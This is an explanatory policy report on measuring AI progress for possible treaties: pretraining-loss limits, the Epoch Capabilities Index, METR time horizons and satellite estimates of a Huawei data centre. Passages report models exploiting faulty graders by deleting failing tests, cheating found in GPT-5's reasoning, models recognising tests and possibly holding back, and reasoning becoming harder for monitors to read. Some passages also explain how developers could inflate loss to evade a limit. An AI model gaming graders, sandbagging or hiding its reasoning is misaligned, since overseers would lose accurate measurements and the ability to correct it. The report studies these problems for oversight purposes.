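Under a common limit of 0.70 per token, a model with longer tokens would comply, while an equally good one with shorter tokens would violate the limit by a wide margin. A developer whose model broke the limit could comply by switching to longer tokens. If GPT-6.2 Astra's tokens average about 4 bytes, its loss of 0.761 per token is about 0.27 bits per byte, which is close to Anthropic's figures, so much of the apparent gap may come from the difference in units.

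Switching to bits per byte doesn't correct for differences in training data. If one of two models with equal overall capability was pretrained on four times as much code, it will do better on a test made of code. OpenAI acknowledges that code would be a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 for this reason. A developer facing a limit on code loss might pretrain on less code and teach the model to program afterwards.

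Microsoft was able to make a fair comparison with OpenAI because the two companies use the same tokeniser and OpenAI let Microsoft use its test set. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, reported that the company's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on that set, about the same as the pretrained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. In his statement, which thezvi reproduces, Suleyman called this access a special case and suggested that developers would need bits per byte and other test sets for wider comparisons.

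Even the comparison among OpenAI's own models may be unreliable. The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the curve's shape, flat for years and then steep, could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. The newsletter calls this unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having little test data.

It also raises the possibility that OpenAI did not correct for the new tokeniser it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens were 5% longer on this code, GPT-4's score of 0.91 would be about 0.96 on the new scale, and the improvement to GPT-4o's 0.904 would be about 0.05 instead of almost nothing. This correction would make the early part of the curve steeper and the acceleration smaller, but the steep fall during 2026 would remain.

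### Models with the same loss and very different abilities

Kaplan mainly objects that pretraining loss can't measure what RL adds. To show this, Kaplan compared the loss figures with Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives most of the figures. Losses in this table can be compared only between models from the same company.

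| Model | Company | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, which scores 12 points higher on the index. Anthropic calculated these scores itself, but outside figures support the order of the reasoning models. Epoch AI puts o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1 on the public version of the index, with 90% intervals that don't overlap.

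Pachocki could reasonably reply that GPT-4.5 was the better starting point, and that OpenAI had not yet given it the training that produced o3. Loss measures a model's potential, which a government might well want to limit, since a thief or a later owner could do the RL themselves. But such a limit won't protect anyone if models that comply with it can already become dangerous. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) considers it plausible that today's pretrained models are good enough for further RL alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build still smarter AI without crossing the loss limit.

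Kaplan's examples all come from 2024 and early 2025, when developers were first learning to train reasoning models and gains from RL were unusually large. Anthropic's newer figures are kinder to loss:

| Anthropic model (2026) | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
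| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Ranking these seven models by loss gives the same order as the index, except that the August model and Opus 5.5 are swapped. When one company applies similar RL to successive models, loss seems to be a decent guide to which is better, though it is a poor guide to the size of the improvement. Fable 5.1 gained almost 5 points over Fable 5 when loss fell by 0.002, while Fable 5.2 gained the same amount over Fable 5.1 when loss fell by 0.011.

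METR found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had begun to fall 4 to 10 times as fast in 2026, but that the capability index did not speed up nearly as much. So negotiators who wanted to slow progress by half would not know how much to slow the decline in loss.

### How a developer could make its loss look worse

Kaplan also expects Goodhart's law to apply. Developers normally try to lower the loss, so they probably don't inflate the figures they publish. Under a limit, they would benefit from a higher loss, and 机器之心 reports several ways to get one without harming the finished model.

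The simplest way to get around the limit is to delay lowering the learning rate, which controls how much the algorithm adjusts the parameters after each batch. Engineers usually lower it towards the end of pretraining, and the loss drops as the parameters settle. A developer could postpone that step until after the official measurement. It could also add training objectives that compete with next-token prediction, or replace it with a different method, such as text diffusion, which generates text by gradually removing noise. It could leave a mismatch between the format of the test text and that of the training data, so that the model assigns probability to the wrong layout. Or it could do some next-token training in the RL stage, where it wouldn't count.

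Larsen and colleagues offer a cruder example. A developer could build an extremely capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, and its perplexity would be infinite because −ln 0 is infinite. To be less obvious, the developer could instead set the probability to one in a billion. Each such token would then add about 20.7 to the total loss, and if one token in 500 contained a Z, the average loss would rise by about 0.04. A model with a loss of 0.72 would appear to have a loss of 0.76. An auditor would easily spot this trick, but subtler ones exist.

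To catch companies that artificially raise their model's loss, auditors would have to read the training code and inspect the data. They might also train the model a little further to see whether the loss quickly drops, which would suggest that somebody had kept it high on purpose. Some cases would remain unclear. Larsen and colleagues point out that a company may have good reasons to adopt a new tokeniser or train a model to predict several tokens at once, and either could change the measured loss.

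Kaplan argues that a capability index is harder to manipulate in this way. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a developer loses nothing if that figure is worse. A worse score on useful tasks, however, means either a worse product or a false report that auditors have a good chance of exposing. Kaplan is right that a weaker model is a worse product, but a low score doesn't require a weaker model or a false report. As with GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a developer could report a low score by running only the plainer harness.

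### Whether a limit on loss would lead to riskier training

Kaplan's most serious warning is that a limit on pretraining alone would lead developers to take a smaller, cheaper pretrained model and apply much more RL to it. The result could be more dangerous than the model they would otherwise have built.

RL relies on automatically graded tasks, called environments. If a grader has a flaw, such as accepting a program that deletes the failing tests, the model can learn to exploit it, and heavier training reinforces this behaviour. Anthropic runs thousands of environments and has traced some recent alignment incidents to faulty ones. In Kaplan's experience with several generations of Claude, stronger pretrained models generalise better from the training meant to make them behave well.

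Anthropic also published scores from an automated audit in which lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. Among four models that went through the same later training, the larger ones scored lower: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

This evidence doesn't fully support the claim. The four models differ in pretraining but share the same RL recipe, so they can show only that a better pretrained model may behave better after similar RL. The warning is about a small model given a lot of RL compared with an equally capable large model given less, and Anthropic published no such comparison. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary and notes that Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for that reason.

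One of Pachocki's reasons for wanting a limit is that better pretraining can make models harder to monitor. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to follow. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what appears in its written reasoning when told to. Kaplan acknowledges these problems but expects developers to be able to strengthen the monitoring models at the same pace, and he considers unrestrained RL the greater risk. Nobody has measured the two risks on a common scale, so the disagreement currently rests on judgements about which problem engineers will find easier to fix.

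### What Anthropic would measure instead

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures. Developers would track capability after all training with an index like Epoch's and test directly whether models can evade monitoring. They would also track how much AI is speeding up AI research and how much of that work still involves people. Embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, would check the results and test unreleased models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, developers would also wait for a period before using a new frontier model to help build its successor.

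Much of this is compatible with Pachocki's essay, which proposes limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and concedes that perplexity does not capture later training. Both companies want to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, and both have committed to embedded evaluators. They also agree that loss is useful for forecasting. On November 30, four days before Kaplan's reply, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. So Anthropic does think that slowing pretraining can help, at least when the delay is voluntary and short.

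The disagreement is over how much weight to give pretraining loss. Kaplan's package covers more of what makes a model dangerous and is harder to evade than a limit on a single number, but it is also harder to turn into a treaty. If a model's loss falls below the permitted minimum while its index score stays under the cap, or the reverse, somebody has to decide which one counts. There is also no agreed way to measure some of the package's components, such as how much AI speeds up research.

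### A secret test set run by a third party

Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset for testing all the leading developers' models. An independent body could, for example, collect unpublished code, prose and scientific writing in several languages, keep it secret and report every model's loss in bits per byte.

This would solve most of the comparison problem. Every model would be tested on the same text, tokenisers would no longer matter much, and a large collection would give less random error than OpenAI's small one. Secrecy would also help, because a developer that didn't know which kinds of text were in the test couldn't neglect only those kinds during pretraining and would have to make the model worse at predicting all text.

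Differences in training data would still affect the results. A Chinese model trained mostly on Chinese text would do worse on a mainly English test than its abilities warranted, so China could train a more capable model before reaching the limit. The parties would have to negotiate the test's mix of languages and subjects, much as American seismologists argued over how to correct for Soviet rock when estimating the size of nuclear tests.

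Running the test is also harder than writing it. The examiners can't send the text to the developer without losing its secrecy, and the developer won't hand over the model, its most valuable file. They would probably need a sealed computer on the developer's premises that takes in the model and the text and releases only the average loss. A developer might still copy the text, so the examiners should replace it regularly. New text has a different floor, however, so a limit of 0.25 bits per byte could be stricter or looser than it was on the old text. The examiners could convert the limit by running a published model on both texts. If it scored 0.30 on the old text and 0.33 on the new, a limit of 0.25 would become roughly 0.275, assuming that other models' scores change in the same proportion.

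Examiners would also need the right version of the model. The model that customers use has been through RL, which changes its probabilities, so its loss on ordinary text no longer shows how good the pretrained version was. The developer would have to supply the version from the end of pretraining, but could instead supply one from a few weeks earlier or from before the drop in the learning rate. That version would score worse, even on a secret test. To prevent this substitution, examiners would need records of the training run and a way to confirm that the finished model came from the version they tested.

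The test can't detect what RL adds later, and it can't stop developers from relying more heavily on RL or from saving better pretraining methods for later use. Larsen and colleagues call these saved methods an overhang. If the limit ended or a company broke it, that company could use all its saved methods in one model and quickly make up most of the lost time. Somebody could also steal the methods first. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on loss, because even a temporary delay gives people more time to prepare and because they expect others to notice the worst cheating. They would much prefer a limit that also restricted research on pretraining methods. To enforce that restriction, inspectors would have to check experiments, which are much smaller than the training runs they are meant to improve.

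## The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons: measuring what models can do

Kaplan would rather test finished models, because a test of pretraining loss can't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Two measures dominate the discussion of how to do that. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR measures how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Both measures use an idea that psychologists developed for exams, that the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between the candidate's ability and the question's difficulty.

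### Joining tests that few models have taken

No single exam suits both GPT-2 and a recent model, but many models in between have taken several exams, and these overlaps show how much harder one exam is than another. Ho and colleagues, whose method Epoch AI uses for the index, assume that

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The logistic function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at x = 0, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

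Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Their program started with the same capability for every model and the same difficulty for every benchmark, then adjusted all the values until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. The calculation did not use release dates or training compute, so the steady rise in capability over time was not built into the method.

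The data don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling both and halving the slopes. Two values therefore have to be set by convention, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

In an invented example, model A is at 140 and model B is at 150. The easy benchmark has a difficulty of 110 and a slope of 0.15, and the hard benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.10.

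| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (140) | σ(4.5) = 98.9% | σ(−1) = 26.9% |
| Model B (150) | σ(6) = 99.8% | σ(0) = 50.0% |

The easy benchmark is saturated. Both models get nearly everything right, and their scores differ by less than one percentage point. A tester who has only the scores must calculate each model's capability from its score p, using C = D + ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ α. If B got one more question in a hundred wrong on the easy benchmark, the estimate of its capability from that benchmark alone would be about 139, below A's. The same change on the hard benchmark would lower the estimate by only 0.4.

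The fitting procedure handles saturated benchmarks fairly well. Changing a model's capability hardly changes its predicted score on them, so the estimate depends largely on harder benchmarks. The method therefore needs harder benchmarks to be available, and according to Epoch AI, most benchmarks saturate within one to three years. Nearly every model scores close to zero on brand-new benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates how hard these are.

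### What a point on the index is worth

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It also warns that other things people care about may not scale linearly with the index. When the index came out, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

Lewis (2026) claims in *General capability* that no measure of AI has equal steps like a thermometer's. If that is right, it is a bigger problem for treaties that limit how fast capability grows than for treaties that cap it. Inspectors can enforce a cap with any scale that ranks models correctly, because they only need to know whether a new model is better or worse than a reference model. Limiting growth to ten points a year, for example, also requires ten points to represent the same improvement every year.

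The errors in the index scores are large compared with the differences that rivals would argue about. In a table of models up to December 2025, Epoch AI scores Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 (interval 151.5 to 158.4) and GPT-5.2 at 152.0 (interval 149.0 to 157.0). These intervals overlap so much that nobody could say with confidence which model was better. The interval for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is 13 points wide, from 139.5 to 152.5. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, so that width is equivalent to about 11 months of progress.

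A model's score can also change when the model hasn't, because Epoch AI refits all the scores together as new results come in. GPT-5 nano, at its high reasoning setting, has 138.8 points in one of Epoch's tables and 139.8 in another. A treaty would have to freeze the calculation, or a model could become illegal because someone tested a different model. It would also have to freeze the list of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, so a delegation could make coding count for more by asking for two coding tests.

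A speed limit would also require a reliable way to detect acceleration. Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data. When progress suddenly doubled in speed, the method usually detected the change within two or three months, but when progress was steady, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating a detected acceleration as a reason to investigate further. A government accused of speeding up on this evidence alone could credibly argue that the result was a false positive.

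### Why the companies' own versions don't match

Anthropic and OpenAI both keep internal versions of the index. According to the online reference entry *Epoch AI*, Anthropic took Epoch's code and added its own benchmarks. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models have scores on both the public and the internal benchmarks.

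Under the formula, private benchmarks get their difficulties from the models that took them. If only a handful of those models also have public scores, small errors in that handful can shift or stretch the whole private part of the scale. A score of 179 on Anthropic's version therefore can't be compared with 179 on Epoch's, and outsiders can't fix this because they can't run the private tests. The internal versions also cover unreleased models, which is why METR could use Anthropic's in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

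OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the index, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is 17% faster than Epoch's figure of 14, which covers a longer period. If a rule limited gains to 15 points a year, OpenAI's figure would exceed the limit and Epoch's would not.

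### Measuring a task by the time it takes a person

The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates a benchmark's difficulty from how well models do on it. METR measures a task's difficulty independently of the models, by timing people on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model equipped with suitable tools, normally six times each, and fits a curve for the chance of success against the logarithm of the human time. One way to write that curve is

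chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, β is the steepness and h is the time horizon. When t equals h the chance is 50%, whatever the steepness. If β is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours. AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and a model's chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's original measurement. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

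The people whom METR times are also new to the code they are given, so they usually take longer than someone who already knew the project would.

### The November 2026 results

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks whose answers can be checked. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. In the paper's full title, they also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure", and METR's earlier work shows how this difficulty grew.

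METR's test suite was running out of tasks that the best models fail. Lee gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. The upper end is high because hardly any tasks were long enough to show where the model stops succeeding. At the current doubling time, going from 5 to 66 hours would take more than a year. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

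Measuring how long people take on longer tasks requires longer human attempts. In January, METR's suite had 228 tasks, of which 31 were listed at eight hours or more (METR, 2026). METR had timed people on only five of those 31, and the other times were estimates. Timing three experts on each of 50 tasks that last 27 hours would take about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work for one person. If only a small team were available, the models' time horizons would have doubled several times before it finished.

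Human performance is also becoming less useful as a comparison for coding and optimisation, where the best models usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tests. The remaining tasks depend on judgement, and nobody can mark them automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people.

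### How solid the horizons are

METR publishes its code and results, so outsiders have been able to redo the analysis. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, looked at the human times, which METR's calculation treats as exact. Counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. If the people METR hired were systematically faster or slower than usual, by about as much as individuals differ, all the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, since multiplying every horizon by the same amount doesn't change how fast they grow.

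That factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress at the current rate. Like the disputed constant for Soviet rock, it would cause more trouble for a fixed limit than for comparisons over time, so a treaty that restricted how fast time horizons could grow would avoid most of the problem.

Such a treaty would also have a problem, because the measured growth rate depends on which tasks are in the suite. When METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one GPT-4 version fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The change would have put a country close to its permitted growth rate over the limit, even if the country had done nothing wrong.

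Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor doesn't always make it harder for an AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results for 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the systems. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models' horizons passed through that easier range in 2023 and 2024, which may account for some of the apparent acceleration at that time.

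### The bias towards work that is easy to mark

Benchmark designers favour tasks that can be marked automatically, because automatic marking is cheap and hard to dispute. Developers also need such tasks for reinforcement learning, so the benchmarks concentrate on the work that training improves most. Epoch AI found that progress had recently accelerated on three measures of capability, all focused on programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress on other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much.

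Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the time horizon is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers. Much of the evidence for this view comes from METR itself, which acknowledges that its tasks involve no other people or agents and rarely penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. METR has also found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked beyond software to areas such as self-driving and computer use. Horizons there also grow exponentially, but from very different starting points, so a model's horizon depends on the domain.

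Time horizons can now be compared with some figures from real work. On the curve with β at 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete 90% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses similar data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do.

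The comparison isn't quite fair. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours might take one of METR's freelancers several days, because the researcher already knows the code. OpenAI's staff may also hand over harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. But these effects are unlikely to explain the whole gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

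This bias matters more to an inspector for some dangers than for others. Hacking is about as easy to mark as any programming task, because a break-in either works or it doesn't, so an inspector should take high scores there at face value. It is much harder to grade whether a model could run a long political influence campaign or talk an amateur through a difficult laboratory procedure, and a good index score is weak evidence about either.

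### How published tests wear out

For a while, SWE-bench Verified was the most quoted test of AI programming. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model writes a fix, and the project's tests check whether it works. OpenAI paid programmers to screen the problems in 2024 and later used the benchmark in comparing GPT-4.1 with GPT-4.5.

OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark. The bugs and their fixes are public, and models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI had also audited some of the tests and found that many of them rejected correct solutions. Familiar problems raise a model's score and faulty tests lower it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. A few months earlier, Ho and colleagues had tried to predict METR's time horizons from SWE-bench Verified scores,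 and their predictions were less accurate than if they had guessed the average every time.

A developer facing a cap would respond to these faults differently from one that wants to impress customers. Test questions in the training data would push its model's score towards the cap, so it would have good reason to filter them out. It would have no reason to report a faulty test that marked the model's correct answers as wrong.

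Test conditions also affect the measured horizon. When METR moved to new testing software, it ran five models on the same tasks with both the old and new versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. These changes are within the error margins, but o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with the old software. METR normally tries several sets of tools on a small group of practice tasks and picks one that suits the model. This requires cooperation and a wish to see the model do well, and an inspector can't count on either.

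A model's score also depends on its inference budget, the amount of computation it can use to answer. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that Fable 5.2 leads the index of another testing firm, Artificial Analysis, at maximum effort but ties with its rivals one setting lower. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra at its second-highest setting scored higher than Fable 5.2 at its highest, at about 5% of the cost. A treaty limit would therefore have to specify an inference budget. If that budget were small, a state could comply in the test and then run the model with a hundred times as much computation.

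### Models that recognise a test

People may behave differently when they know they are being assessed, and AI models increasingly show signs of recognizing when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports the model's safety tests, records more of these signs than before. Anthropic also saw an increase in Fable 5.2.

A model can recognise a test without deliberately failing it. If it behaves better because it suspects an audit, measurements of its conduct will be distorted, but its score on a mathematics exam may not change. The evidence that models deliberately underperform on capability tests is weaker. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR used another AI to read the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says this helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be holding back, and also exposed many cases of cheating. METR also gave OpenAI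 a checklist of questions about whether anything in the model's training might make the results misleading, and the answers raised METR's confidence.

Neither safeguard would be easy to apply in a treaty. The checklist depends on honest answers from the developer being inspected. Reading the reasoning works only while models write it out legibly, which they may do less as pretraining improves. A government could also train its model to do badly on anything that resembles an inspection.

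One fairly good countermeasure would be for inspectors to train the model briefly on tasks like those in the test and see whether its score jumps by far more than so little practice should produce. A model tends to recover a hidden ability with much less training than it would need to gain one it lacked. Inspectors would need permission to modify a copy of the model, which is a much bigger request than asking it questions.

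### One general ability, or several

There is decent evidence that a single underlying ability explains most of what models can do. If so, these faults matter less, because errors in individual tests would average out. With one capability number for each model, Ho and colleagues' formula accounts for 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. The same number accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which were not used to calculate it. For a typical single benchmark, the figure is 62%.

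These correlations make the index look somewhat better than it is. They cover models from several years, so they partly reflect general improvement over time, as Pachocki's history of falling loss does. Governments would want to compare rival models of about the same date, and differences in what those models are good at are easier to see. Claude models do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests working out where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models do the reverse. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham in which two components explain most of the variation. One is general capability, and Burnham calls the other "Claudiness", meaning good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics.

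An index can also almost completely miss a model's strength in one field. Suppose a model scores 50% on each of 41 benchmarks, all with the slope of the hard one in the earlier example, and one of them tests hacking. Its developer then trains it to score 100% on that benchmark without improving on the others. Each index point corresponds to about 2.5 percentage points on every benchmark, so a 50-point gain on one of the 41 raises the index by about half a point, which is well within the error margin. Epoch AI says that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field.

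Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and the cybersecurity index includes hacking tests that the general index leaves out. A treaty could set a limit for each dangerous field alongside a general one. The field limits would rest on fewer tests and so have wider margins of error, and the treaty's drafters would have to identify every dangerous field in advance. The general limit would provide some protection in fields they missed. Governments already know they are worried about hacking and biology, so it would be a mistake to rely on the general limit for those fields.

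### What inspectors could use

Secret tests would guard against contamination, as they would under a limit on loss, and testers already use them. METR keeps some tasks private and will test an openly published model only through a hosting company that agrees to retain no data. Rival states would find it harder to agree on who writes the questions. Each side could write half and reveal them only on the day of the test. Every model would take both halves, and inspectors could use Ho and colleagues' method to put the two halves on one scale. Both governments would then see if Chinese models did consistently better on the Chinese half than their overall scores predicted, and American models on the American half.

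The parties to an agreement could use openly published models to keep a limit consistent when the test changes, as with loss. Anyone can keep a copy of a DeepSeek model and run it again in five years, whereas a commercial model may be withdrawn. If the limit were "no better than these three published models on this year's questions", the parties could replace the questions without renegotiating a number. They would still have to agree on the tools and budget for each model.

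METR is the closest to a neutral tester at present. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes it as a 30-person nonprofit in Berkeley, funded mainly by philanthropy, that accepts free computing credits but no money from the major AI companies. This makes it reasonably independent for the purpose of informing the American public. But the Chinese government would see an American organisation that depends on American companies for access, and would want its own people present during testing.

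The testers would also have to show that they had tested the right system. They could record a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single parameter, and later check it against the file in use. But customers use a commercial service, which can switch between models in the middle of a test for ordinary reasons, and a fingerprint of one model wouldn't reveal the switch. In OpenAI's comparison, Fable 5.2 has a score for only 113 of the 122 tasks, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model had been used. Inspectors would need to test the whole service, and to test the strongest model separately with the best tools available.

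Timing is the last difficulty. METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, has skipped several important ones for lack of capacity, and publishes horizons only for models that are already public. A developer can use a new model for its own research months before releasing it. A treaty meant to control such use would have to require the test when training ends, before any employee gets access, and the developer would pay for idle chips while waiting for the result.

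## Horinger: estimating a country's computing capacity from outside

Testers can only measure models they are given access to. A large number of chips is harder to hide than a model, because it needs a large building, a lot of electricity and cooling. In November 2026, Epoch AI used satellite images to estimate the capacity of a data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, owned by Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. The estimate was about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

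### From cooling towers to megawatts

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building gives a rough idea of how much power the computers inside can draw. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, describe a campus with three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The buildings in the northern zone have few cooling towers or none, so they probably don't hold powerful AI chips. That left four finished buildings with dense cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the next step:

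IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Analysts count the units, measure their fans, and predict each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. For the four buildings at Horinger, the result was 286 megawatts.

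Epoch checked its method against a permit for a Google site in Omaha. From seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, it estimated 210.5 megawatts. The permit listed a flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch mistakenly applied its cooling-tower formula to air-cooled condensers and got an implausible 1.5 gigawatts for one building. A cooling unit's true capacity can be double or half the prediction, but Epoch thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time. Epoch also estimated Horinger's power from its substation, at 304 megawatts, and from its backup generators, at 230, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

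A finished building may still be empty, so Epoch looked for signs of activity. Some satellite images show coloured ghosts around the cooling fans. These appear when a fan is turning, because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. Epoch also saw parked cars outside and what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. It concluded that three of the four buildings were running and that the last would start in December.

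Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* then multiplies the capacity by 76%, the reported share of server racks in use across the wider development area. Nobody outside Huawei knows whether the same share of its own racks is in use. The adjustment lowers the figure for all four buildings from 286 to about 217 megawatts, of which the three in operation account for 170.

### From megawatts to chips

The number of chips follows from the power each one needs:

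chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead)

The overhead here covers the rest of the server and the network. Epoch's published figures of 170 megawatts and about 113,000 chips work out to roughly 1,500 watts per chip, including its share of everything else. Dividing by 1.74, the overhead Epoch normally uses for chips not made by Nvidia, would give about 865 watts for the chip itself.

But satellite images can't show which chips are in the racks. Epoch inferred the type from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into use four months after they are sold. On that basis, the first building holds a mixture of Huawei's Ascend 910C and the older 910B, and the other two hold only the 910C. The total is about 105,000 of the newer chips and 8,000 of the older. This is at least plausible, since Horinger would have about 11% of the estimated 907,000 910Cs that Huawei had sold by the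 end of March.

Misidentifying the chips would throw off the estimate more than most errors in estimating cooling. Colossus 2 supports about 1,175 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and Horinger about 476. If Huawei had somehow filled the same buildings with the Nvidia chips used in Colossus 2, 170 megawatts would support about 200,000 H100-equivalents, two and a half times Epoch's estimate. A treaty limit in megawatts would favour the country with more efficient chips by the same factor.

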